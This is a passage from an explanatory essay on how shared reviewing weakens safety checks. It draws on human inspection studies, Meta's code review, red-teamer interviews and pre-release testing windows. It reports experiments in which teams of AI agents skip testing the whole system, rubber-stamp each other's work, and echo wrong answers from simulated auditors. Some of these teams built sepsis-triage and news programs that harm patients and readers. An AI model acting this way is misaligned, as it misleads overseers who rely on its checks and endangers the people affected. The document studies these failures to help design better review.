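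The second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms than people working alone, which suggests that they wanted more certainty before marking anything. In an AI review, a reviewer might similarly not report an ambiguous result because the previous team hadn't flagged it. That would spare the company some needless investigations but risk missing a real warning.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

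In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) replaced the first human inspector with a robot. They analysed results from 42 students, who searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Half worked alone. The others saw boards on which a robot arm called Panda had supposedly marked the defects, although it hadn't inspected anything. The marks were all correct in the first three quarters of the session. In the last quarter, five defects had no mark.

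People working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups searched nearly the whole surface of the boards and took about the same time, speeding up from 19 seconds per image to 11. Both groups also said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues think the people who followed the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

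The statistical evidence for this is thin. The researchers report p = 0.029, but their test statistic (Z = −1.83) gives a p-value of about 0.07 in an ordinary two-sided test. The result seems to be significant only because they used a one-sided test for a drop. That choice is defensible because they predicted a drop in advance, but the result still needs replication.

The cause is also uncertain. Before the five unmarked defects appeared, the people working after the robot had looked at 240 boards with no defects left for them to find. People are known to miss things more often when those things are rare, even when they work alone. From what they had seen, they had also learned that the robot missed nothing. Either the rarity of defects or their belief about the robot could lower their attention, even if they didn't feel that it shared their responsibility. An experimenter could separate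 these explanations by giving people working alone boards with equally few defects and telling them nothing about a robot.

Even so, the experiment shows why hours worked and attacks tried are imperfect measures of a red-teamer's effort. A tester can run the usual attacks for the usual number of hours and read the replies without thinking carefully about them.

### Naming one reviewer at Meta

The largest experiment on shared reviewing concerns diffusion of responsibility. At Meta, at least one reviewer must approve each code change, and the change's author can ask either a particular person or a whole team to review it. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected that requests to teams were slow because each member assumed someone else would take them.

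In an experiment at Meta, researchers split 12,500 code authors evenly into two groups. In one group, when an author had asked only a team to review a change, software also assigned the review to one person, chosen at random from the three reviewers it ranked highest. Time in review fell by 11.6%. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly between the groups. One programmer worried that the named reviewers would neglect their other reviews, but the researchers found no significant slowdown in changes that already had a named reviewer. Meta then adopted the system for all changes sent only to a team.

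Part of the gain might have come from picking a suitable person, since the software chose among likely experts. An earlier experiment by the same researchers is some evidence against this. They improved the software's recommendations, so that the people it suggested more often did the review, but reviews didn't become faster.

Rigby and colleagues did not measure thoroughness, since they did not count the defects that reviewers found or missed. A review can become faster because someone starts it sooner or because they approve the change without reading it properly. The researchers tracked viewing time to guard against careless approval, but in the robot experiment, people spent the same time on the boards and still seem to have found fewer defects. Comparing the bugs that surfaced later in code from the two groups would have been more informative.

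The Meta result applies most directly to alerts that any of several employees could investigate. If five people can see the same warning about a model, assigning it to one of them should get someone working on it sooner. The result is less relevant to OpenAI's launch review, where the red team and the Safety Advisory Group have different jobs and probably know which of them should act.

### When people work harder because of others

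Sharing a task can also increase effort, because people sometimes work harder to make up for a colleague who is doing badly. Cymek (2024) cites earlier experiments that found this effect, called social compensation. The free-riding model also predicts that a later reviewer who sees sloppy earlier work will work harder.

This could protect an AI review chain from a weak early review, but only if later reviewers can tell it was weak. An inspector who finds a crack in a board that a partner passed knows the partner missed it. When a red team reports no serious problems, the next reviewer can't tell from that alone whether the model was safe or the team did a poor job. A list of what the team tried would help the reviewer judge.

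People may work harder in groups even when their colleagues are competent. Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues, in *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, reanalysed 302,576 swimming performances in individual and relay races and report evidence that teams can bring out extra effort. In another paper, Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues review field and written-scenario studies in which people often worked harder in groups than alone, and argue that psychologists came to see effort losses as almost inevitable partly because they relied mainly on laboratory experiments. The psychologist Ann-Kathrin Torka said in TU Dortmund's *Teamarbeit und Motivation* (2021) that researchers had also tended to look for either gains or losses.

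A swimming relay is a poor model for two people checking the same thing, though, because no swimmer can do another's leg and everyone can see each swimmer's time. Outside testers with separate assignments and published reports are somewhat like the swimmers. Two internal teams that run overlapping tests and put their findings into one shared document are more like the pairs in the control room.

### From inspection to red-teaming

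None of these experiments involved AI red-teamers, and most used students with no career at stake. People in a laboratory also know that someone is watching them. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, Cymek said that researchers need to test the effect in real workplaces with skilled workers. The Berlin researchers expect larger losses there when shifts are long, the work is routine and workers get little feedback.

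Trials with nurses show that trained staff can benefit from a second check. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) found that two nurses caught more medication errors than one in a simulation, though pairs still missed many. But we can't tell from a pair's total whether each nurse tried less hard than they would have alone. In real hospitals, the second check may not happen at all. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of thirteen studies, found that reported compliance with double-checking ranged from 52% to 97%.

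Red-teaming is less repetitive than any of these tasks. A specialist who finds a new way to make a model misbehave can earn recognition for it, and two specialists are less interchangeable than two people looking for the same letter. Both differences should reduce shirking. The feedback experiments also suggest that people keep up their effort when they expect someone to assess their individual work, and red-teamers often put their names on their findings.

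But a reputation for finding flaws doesn't give red-teamers feedback on the ones they miss. The Berlin researchers had created the failures themselves, so they could tell participants how many they had overlooked. After an ordinary red-team exercise, nobody knows how many flaws remain. A red-teamer who finds two impressive problems and stops early may look better than one who searches thoroughly and finds a single dull one.

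Red-teamers also have more freedom to stop than the inspectors in Berlin, who had to go through all 320 images, however little attention they paid to each one. A red-teamer usually decides which kinds of attack to try and when further searching is pointless. Knowing that another team will follow could affect those decisions, even if the red-teamer works just as hard until stopping.

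## Experiments on teams of AI agents

AI agents, which are language models given a role, a set of tools and some freedom to act, now do some of the work in review chains. OpenAI runs automated attacks on its own models before launch and uses agents to help monitor them afterwards. Scientific publishing has gone further. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 papers in its main track. Agents may slack off in different situations than people do, but they are easier to study because an experimenter can rerun the same team dozens of times and read a full transcript of each member's actions.

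### One agent against a team of nine

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming job either to one agent or to a team of a project manager and eight coders that all ran on the same model. In the main experiment, the job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The manager split the work into eight modules, one for each coder. The coders shared a set of files but couldn't message each other.

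The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, so a program that stayed within it would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. Meeting the 95% goal meant catching 27 of the 28, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient even if the program treated no healthy patients. The safety score, which is the share of sepsis cases caught, therefore depends heavily on which goal the agents chose to give up.

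The researchers also used a news task, in which the agents had to build a program that recommends 50 articles. The program had to attract many views while avoiding misinformation. They ran each model about 30 times in each arrangement. The table shows how many points lower the team's average safety score was than the single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
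| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So a developer can't assume that a more capable model will make a better team, or infer a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent.

### Testing, discovering and fixing

To find out where the teams went wrong, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read every transcript from the sepsis task. It recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program on real patient data, whether any had discovered that it was harming patients, and whether any had tried to fix this. Teams running on Mythos Preview did each of these less often than a single agent did, even though a team got credit if just one of its nine agents did it.

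The researchers then asked how much of the gap these behaviours could account for, using a method called mediation analysis. Their full regression has this form:

safety score = model + arrangement + 0.096T − 0.176D + 0.358F

T, D and F equal 1 if an agent tested, discovered harm or attempted a fix, respectively, and 0 otherwise. D has a negative coefficient, probably because agents discover harm more often when there is more of it. Without these three terms, a single agent scores 24.1 points higher than a team, averaged over the models. The advantage falls to 18.4 points after adding T, 16.8 after adding T and D, and 3.9 after adding all three. The three behaviours account for 84% of the advantage, and the remaining 3.9 points are not statistically significant.

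That 84% is not a causal estimate, because the researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but not the testing or the fixing. The team arrangement did cause the lower scores, but an agent that gives more weight to patients' lives might both test more and set a more cautious threshold for treatment. The regression's estimate for testing would then include some of the threshold's effect. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgements, though it had to support each one with a verbatim quotation.

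Srinivasan and colleagues call the whole pattern diffusion of responsibility, though failing to test is closer to social shirking. The experiment doesn't establish shirking, however, because each coder was told to build one module, and a coder that left the other modules alone was following instructions. The researchers acknowledge that this can be sensible, since an agent that goes beyond its assignment can cause harm. The team's problem was that the manager had divided up the construction and, in most runs, nobody had the job of checking the result. A release chain would have the same problem if specialists each tested for one kind of harm and nobody asked whether the model as a whole was safe.

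### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues tried review as one remedy. They had a separate reviewer approve each coder's work, had the coders review each other, or had the manager review everyone. They also tried a version of each arrangement in which they told reviewers to test how the work affected the safety of the whole system and to send it back if they had concerns. None of these reliably closed the gap, even though a coder couldn't finish a module without approval.

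Appointing a safety lead worked better. The manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the whole system and should fix any problem in any module did not reliably help. This difference is the experiment's best evidence that sharing responsibility weakens it, because in both cases the coders had permission to fix everything. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the lead had overall safety as a distinct assignment, while the eight coders had it on top of their modules. It does fit a result from Meta, where reviews moved faster when software named one person from the team.

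The most reliable remedy was to add a safety lead and have the manager write a document, before work began, setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe. The table gives the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
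| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The document and the lead seem to work in different ways. Testing, discovery and fixing account for 76% of the lead's gain on the sepsis task but 6% of the document's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made coders more cautious within their own modules but did not make them look at the work as a whole.

On the news task, having a lead made almost no difference without the document. The three behaviours explain only 16% of the single agent's advantage on this task, and that share narrowly misses statistical significance. Agents in ordinary teams discovered harm in only about 7% of the news runs, compared with 27% of the sepsis runs. The task was also odd. It asked for a list of 50 articles with at most 5% misinformation, but the test set had only 45 genuine articles, so any full list contained at least 10% misinformation.

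A third set of tasks asked for consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients, and an AI judge scored the ethics of each proposal. Teams running on Opus 4.1 clearly scored lower than a single agent, and teams on Opus 4.7 sometimes did. The other models had smaller gaps. Adding an ethics lead who had authority over the team but was outside the chain of delegation raised the Opus 4.1 team's score above the single agent's, and adding a safety document raised it further. For human reviewers, the nearest equivalent to the ethics lead is a named person with the power to stop a release.

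All of these results come from Claude models, and the models' maker, Anthropic, funded the work through a fellowship programme. Other companies' models may divide responsibility differently.

### Reviewers who approve without checking

The experiment followed up on *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which first reported the gap on these tasks. The coding agents in that study had to get each other's approval, but in the transcripts, reviewers tended to just run the existing tests and approve the work. In one news run, an agent wrote an evaluation script that favoured misinformation and sent it to a second agent for approval. The second agent had built a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the script without mentioning that the two conflicted.

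In another run, one agent wrote in the documentation that the program would minimise misinformation, while a different agent wrote code that ranked likely misinformation first. Of the 50 articles this program recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent's program. A reviewer who read both files would have seen the contradiction.

Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make agents scrutinise their own work less. The later experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because its ordinary teams had no reviewers and still did much worse than a single agent on several models. Dividing the work seems to be enough to cause the problem. It also changed what the agents built on the news task. Single agents mostly combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while teams almost always left the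 safeguards out. That could explain why testing and fixing account for so little of the gap there.

The gap also depends on the details of the team. Shen and colleagues measured a gap of 15 points for Opus 4.1 on the sepsis task, while Srinivasan and colleagues measured 5. The gap nearly vanished for Opus 4.5 on the sepsis and consulting tasks but reappeared on the sepsis task in newer models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed no general gap, mainly because single agents already scored badly on ethics.

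### Checking alone and checking in a chain

None of this tests whether an agent checks less carefully because another agent will check too. *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (2026) comes closer, with an experiment on agents that guard a software release process, working either alone or in a chain of three. The agent that scanned code for threats blocked 41% of the bad changes when alone and 30% in a chain. The other two agents, a reviewer and an approver, blocked few changes either way, but each blocked fewer in the chain.

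The scanner's drop from 41% to 30% was not statistically significant with about 60 trials per arrangement (p = 0.25), and the paper concludes that agents differ from people in this respect. The data can't support that conclusion, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 28 percentage points to a rise of 6, so the true effect could be large or absent. The measured drop is a relative loss of about a quarter, roughly what Cymek found when people shared the monitoring of a machine. The paper estimates that about 300 trials would settle the question, which is a manageable number for an experiment on software.

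*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) tested agents making decisions in pairs and found that what they said about responsibility had little relation to how far they compromised. Asking agents what they feel responsible for would therefore not be enough to tell how they will act.

There is better evidence on what agents do with work that an earlier agent has finished. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the last two steps of a conference's peer review, using eight models from several developers. One agent read a submitted paper, four reviews and the rebuttal, then recommended whether to accept the paper. A second agent read the same material and the recommendation, then made the decision. In the difficult cases, three vague reviews argued against the conference's actual decision and one detailed review argued for it.

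The second agent agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases. When the researchers told it to decide for itself and to overrule recommendations that merely counted votes, it still agreed in 891 of 939. Two agents that read the same documents would often agree anyway, so this doesn't prove that the second deferred to the first. But a second sign-off that changes about 1% of decisions adds very little protection either way.

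Together, the two agents sided with the vague majority 48% of the time. If they had seen only the paper, the models would have reached the same decision about 31% of the time, so the reviews accounted for roughly 17 percentage points. Telling them to decide independently lowered the total to 28%.

The same models were much better at catching errors they could look up. When Xie and colleagues planted a false procedural fact in a lawyer's argument, agents playing the judge repeated it as true in only 2.9% of rulings, since the correct fact was in the case record. Agents that summarised evidence for a parliamentary committee did worse. In 20% to 65% of the claims they cited, depending on the model, they left out both of the limitations the witness had stated. An agent summarising red-team results for a safety board might correct a wrong number and still leave out the warning that the testers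 had only three days.

Some models also abandon a correct answer when others disagree. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, gave models problems along with a wrong answer endorsed by simulated auditors. When two auditors agreed, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on programming problems fell from 100% to 23%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never adopted the auditors' answer. Despite the paper's title, this looks more like conformity than loafing, because 68% of the reasoning behind GPT-5.4's answers to those programming problems was valid. The model had often reasoned correctly and then reported the auditors' conclusion. Hiding the earlier verdict from such a reviewer might help.

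### Reviewers who repeat one another

Even AI reviewers that can't see each other's work may notice the same things. Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which are made by different companies. The scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper.

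But the AI reviewers repeated each other much more than the humans did. The researchers compared every criticism from one reviewer with every criticism from another. The two criticisms made the same point in about 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3% of pairs from two humans.

That sevenfold difference exaggerates the contrast because the researchers limited each AI reviewer to five criticisms, and longer lists produce many more pairs, most of which can't match. AI reviewers made an average of 4.2 criticisms each, and humans made 8.8. Two AI reviewers therefore had about 18 pairs of criticisms and nearly four matches, or close to one match per criticism. Two humans had about 77 pairs and between two and three matches, or roughly one for every three criticisms. On this rough calculation, AI reviewers overlapped about three times as much as humans.

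Overlap between reviewers matters only if they miss important flaws. One AI reviewer raised 36% of the human criticisms that the scientists had rated as correct, significant and well supported. Three AI reviewers, using models from three companies, together raised 59%. They would have raised about 74% if they had found these criticisms independently of one another.

A panel of both humans and AIs looks more useful. A single AI reviewer's criticisms overlapped with a human's only slightly more than another human's did. No human had raised 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms, and most of these were correct. One scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had read a paper's source code, which the scientist rarely had time to do. Human specialists knew what was normal in their field, while the AI reviewers often demanded too much.

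Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. The 60% figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't directly measure how often one model fails where another succeeds, which a company would need to know before adding a second AI reviewer.

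*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher agreement in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If two excellent forecasters each give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they make the same error without sharing any flaw.

Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than the grader, because their wrong answers counted as correct whenever the grader had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of better models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the grader had erred. Using an older model this way to grade a more capable new one would therefore tend to understate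 what the new model can do.

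## What red-teamers and AI engineers say about their responsibility

Researchers have also interviewed the people who test AI models about their part in a release. A tester might give three easily confused reasons for leaving something unchecked. "It is not my job" is a claim about whose task it is to check. "I have no power to change it" means the tester expects a finding to make no difference. Only the third, "Someone later will catch it", is social shirking, because the tester does less when another check follows.

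One way to tell apart testers' reasons for not looking harder is to ask what would change their behavior. A tester who thinks the work belongs to another team would do it if a manager assigned it to them. One who feels powerless would look harder if their findings could delay a launch. One who relies on a later reviewer would look harder on hearing that the review had been cancelled, even if their own assignment and authority stayed the same.

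### Pressure to find less

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red-teaming generative AI. Five were red-teamers inside technology companies, two worked for outsourcing firms, three were engineers who did red-teaming alongside their main job, and five were university researchers. The other two were a product manager and an outside expert on risk. More than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. The interviewers asked about their daily work, how they chose their methods, and how their organisations affected the results.

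Eleven participants described red-teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. By then, a serious finding can require expensive rework. One outsourced red-teamer said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the team should let the "blue team" (the group defending the system) win to avoid trouble later. On a government project, six junior red-teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers.

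Another outsourced red-teamer tested weather-prediction software. His team got into the system through a back door, paused the sensors that fed it, and produced fake disaster reports. The leadership at first thought the fake reports might help promote the product on social media, but later angrily ordered the team to stop attacking. The testers had found a flaw in the system's basic design, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

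In both cases, managers gave testers a reason to find fewer flaws. This would lower the catch rate just as social shirking would, but neither tester was counting on someone else to find them. Telling red-teamers like these to take more responsibility would do little good, because the pressure came from their managers.

Red-teamers in industry also had limited say over what to test. One worked in a team of four at a social media company, where each member monitored a separate part of a list of keywords and discussions stayed within that list. This account is the closest anyone in the study comes to saying "it is not my job". The arrangement resembles the teams of AI coders in which each agent built its own module and nobody had to check the whole program. The tester may have done the assigned work carefully, but nobody on the team had the job of looking for harms outside the list.

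### Relying on an earlier check

The clearest case of relying on another check comes from the risk expert, who helped test a government chatbot. The expert recalled a manager telling the red team to use its imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any attack documented online. The manager seems to have assumed this without any test result to support it.

Assuming that "someone earlier has already caught it" can also be social shirking, if it leads a reviewer to check less without good evidence that the earlier check worked. But the manager wanted the red team to spend its time on new attacks, which could be a sensible division of labour. Which one it was depends on whether the engineers knew that they alone were now checking the documented attacks. If they expected the red team to try those attacks too, perhaps nobody tried them.

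Ren and colleagues argue more broadly that when defenders strengthen a system in advance against the standard categories of attack, organisations push red-teamers to find new attacks at the expense of thoroughly testing known weaknesses. A red team that found no new attack would leave the next reviewer with little evidence about the known ones.

Red-teamers who work closely with developers can also miss the same flaws the developers missed, even when they work hard. One university researcher said that red-teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for flaws suggested by that training, which makes them less creative and leads them into the developers' "defense trap".

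### When a later check makes people work harder

An engineer who tested a virtual make-up and clothing app said that early results fell short of Apple's App Store standards, and that this put the team under a lot of pressure. Apple's check came later, but it seems to have given the team more work. Apple could visibly reject the app, so the team couldn't quietly leave a problem for Apple.

An engineer at an e-commerce company said it aimed to be the second least compliant in the industry, because violations were common and regulators were unlikely to single it out. The company cut corners because it expected nobody to catch it, which is almost the opposite of social shirking. A stronger regulator would probably have made it more careful.

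Some interviewees accepted responsibility outright. One researcher compared red teams to security guards for AI. An engineer working on a psychological therapy system said that when testers showed signs of distress, the team arranged for a counsellor to follow up and considered this its duty.

### What testers think happens to their findings

*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews conducted between August 2023 and May 2024, and on observation of three public testing events. The interviewees included company staff, academics, people with government experience, contracted testers and community college students. The researchers wanted to know how people do red-teaming, who should take part, and what companies do with the results.

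Many interviewees doubted that red-teaming results led to much change. Will, a cybersecurity specialist, called red-teaming "kind of a waste of time" where developers had no process for acting on the findings. David, an academic who audits algorithms, had taken part in one exercise and couldn't tell what would change because of it. The developers had told him they might use the testers' prompts to update their safety filters. According to Singh and colleagues, organisations rarely told outside testers what they had done about the problems the testers found.

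This matters for effort as well as morale. A tester who never hears whether a report led to a fix can't learn which kinds of finding are useful, and may reasonably conclude that searching longer is pointless. The Berlin experiments suggest that people keep up their effort when they expect feedback on their own work, and these testers were getting very little feedback.

Jasmine, who worked on AI safety in industry, described a different kind of powerlessness. She could change a model's training data and objective, but not how customers later adapted and used it. In her view, the people who know how to reduce harm work far upstream of the people with the power to do so. She complained that even a careful check at her stage couldn't predict what would happen at the next, but she didn't treat this as an excuse not to check.

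Confidentiality agreements can stop a finding from reaching the company. Contracted testers often decided not to report a safety issue to the company that had hired them, because they might later want to discuss it publicly without breaking their agreement. Adding or removing other reviewers would not have changed that decision, so it differs from diffusion of responsibility, although in both cases someone knows about a problem and doesn't report it.

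Paras, whose company had enrolled him in red-teaming, comes closest of any of them to saying that someone later will catch a problem. He said, "Nobody is using the red team to prove a system is safe." A separate measurement phase did that afterwards. He explained that one harmful output isn't enough to base a policy on, so people look for more examples, work out whether they form a pattern, and label them, which takes a long time. A company can't measure everything at once, so giving one problem priority delays work on the others.

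Paras describes two jobs, one that discovers problems and another that establishes how common they are. He doesn't say that red-teamers search less because measurement comes later. The arrangement could still fail if the measurement team only measured what the red team had found. A harm the red team overlooked would then never reach the stage that is supposed to prove the system safe, even if everyone did their own job well.

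It could also fail if later reviewers read too much into a clean report. Paras compared red-teaming to a rapid Covid test, where a positive result probably means there is a problem but a negative result is weak evidence that there isn't one. If an executive treats "the red team found nothing serious" as proof of safety, while the red team expects that proof to come later, nobody has shown that the system is safe.

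Paras also said that companies invest heavily in testing before launch because they don't want the public to find faults in the first week. Here too, the prospect of later scrutiny makes people more careful, which fits Cymek's suggestion that first inspectors may work harder when a partner will see their marks.

### How often each explanation appears

The table counts the interviewees whose published quotations come close to each statement. For Singh and colleagues, it covers the two chapters on how people do red-teaming and what follows from it. None of the interviewees used the exact words, so the counts involve some judgement.

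| Statement | Ren and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "It is not my job" | 1 | 2 |
| "I have no power to change it" | 2 | 3 |
| "Someone later will catch it" | 0 | 0 |

Paras, Will and the tester with the keyword list fall under "it is not my job". Will thought that routine scanning should happen before a red team arrives. Will also falls under "I have no power to change it", as do Jasmine, David and the two outsourced red-teamers whose managers wanted the defenders to win.

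These numbers don't measure how common each attitude is among red-teamers, because researchers choose quotations to illustrate their own themes. The zeros are also less informative than they look, because Ren and colleagues found that organisations often treated red-teaming as the final safety check before release, and someone who believes they are last has no later reviewer to rely on. A red-teamer at OpenAI does have later reviewers, since findings there go to the Safety Advisory Group and then to leadership.

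### Earlier studies of AI engineers

Before red-teaming became common, researchers had noticed AI practitioners placing responsibility elsewhere. Orr and Davis (2020) described practitioners who saw themselves as intermediaries. Widder and Nafus (2023) described engineers who placed responsibility with others in the supply chain, the people and companies whose parts go into a finished AI product.

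People who describe themselves as intermediaries carrying out other people's decisions are mostly claiming that they lack power, while an engineer who thinks harm is the responsibility of whoever builds the final product is mostly saying "it is not my job". That engineer is shirking only if they would have checked more carefully with nobody after them in the chain, and knowing where they place responsibility doesn't show whether they would have.

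### What AI red teams could borrow from cybersecurity

Some of these complaints are about missing agreements between testers and the organisations they test. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red-teaming should become a branch of cybersecurity red-teaming, which has decades of established practice. One benefit they expect is "mutual accountability with formal rules of engagement". Rules of engagement are terms the two sides settle before a test, such as what the testers may attack and whom they must tell.

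Their evidence comes partly from a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. The AI papers did not report a pre-engagement stage, when the two sides would normally settle such terms. None of the cybersecurity papers reported a team attacking an AI component. The review covers only published work, though, so it could miss AI red teams that agree on terms without writing about it.

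Written rules for the weather software test could have specified who could halt the attacks and who had to respond once the team found the flaw. The leadership could still have stopped the test, but would have had to do so openly. Rules could also require a company to tell outside testers what became of their findings, which would have answered David's complaint.

It is less clear whether rules of engagement would reduce social shirking. Sinha and colleagues argue for a change in practice but don't test whether formal rules make anyone check more carefully. Testers who see every later review listed in an agreement might even feel they can stop early. Many weaknesses in AI systems also have no known fix, so a company can promise to respond to a finding but often can't promise to repair the flaw.

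Critics of the proposal think that AI systems differ too much from ordinary software, and that adopting cybersecurity's structure now would hold the field back. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness lies in the model or in the software around it. That is a good reason for AI and cybersecurity teams to work together, but it doesn't establish who should be responsible for a missed flaw.

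### Why interviews can miss reduced effort

People may not notice that they are checking less. In the Berlin experiments, people who shared the control room with a crewmate reported similar motivation to those working alone, and people who followed the robot said they had put in a lot of effort. If an interviewer had asked any of them whether they had relied on their partner, they might have sincerely but wrongly said no.

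Those who do notice have reasons not to say so. Blaming a manager or a missing process is easier than admitting that you skipped part of a test because another team would review the system later. The plainest account of careless work in Singh and colleagues is about other people. Ryan, a security specialist, said that crowdworkers (people paid per small online task) hurry so that they can get paid. Pay explains their reduced effort without any reference to later reviewers.

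Neither set of researchers designed their interviews to detect social shirking. Ren and colleagues came closest by asking how participants worked with other departments before and after identifying risks. A better interview would ask participants to list the tests they considered but didn't run, explain why they left each one out, and name anyone they expected to run it instead. The researchers could then ask that person whether they ran the test, or even knew about it.

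Launch approvers are also largely missing from these studies. Ren and colleagues don't list anyone who approves releases, and the closest role they list is product manager. Singh and colleagues describe jobs only broadly to protect people's identities, so their industry interviewees could include an approver, but no description mentions one. An approver can rely on every earlier sign-off, so may be especially tempted to assume that others have already checked. We can't learn from interviews with red-teamers whether approvers do this, because red-teamers rarely see how closely anyone reads their reports.

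## How much time testers are given before a release

Testers may also leave something unchecked because they run out of time before the release date. The testing window is the time between a tester's first access to a model and the decision to release it. Companies disclose these windows irregularly, in system cards and testers' reports, and newspapers have learned of others from staff. Since 2025, the disclosed windows for outside testers have mostly ranged from a few days to three weeks.

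### What companies and testers have disclosed

In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing times that companies and testers had published up to April 2026. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The list also leaves out releases with no published testing time, so it can't show how much time testers typically get.

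The table below draws on that list and adds two newspaper investigations of OpenAI and METR's reports on two OpenAI models. The Washington Post published one investigation in July 2024, and the Sun Journal reprinted it. The Financial Times published the other in April 2025, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises it. AISI (the UK's AI Security Institute) and CAISI (the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) are government bodies that test models. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during its development, and a dash means the source doesn't give the version.

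| Model and release | Tester | Time | Version tested | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Staff and outside testers | About six months | – | The Decoder |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | February checkpoint | Google |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | Launch candidate | Sun Journal |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About ten weeks before launch (inferred) | Various checkpoints | OpenAI |
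| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | – | METR |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | – | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | Staff and outside testers | "Just days" | Checkpoints | The Decoder |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | – | OpenAI (15 days), METR (three weeks) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks, with access from four weeks before release | – | METR |
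| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI | Access from 7 days before release | Early checkpoint | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Early, then final | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | – | Anthropic |
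| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | – | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint | METR (2026) |

These windows did not shrink steadily. METR had six days with o1-preview, about three weeks with GPT-5 a year later, and then two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The six-month figure for GPT-4 is also less certain than it looks, because OpenAI's system card gives only the date when the company began recruiting outside experts, seven months before launch, and not how long any of them had the model.

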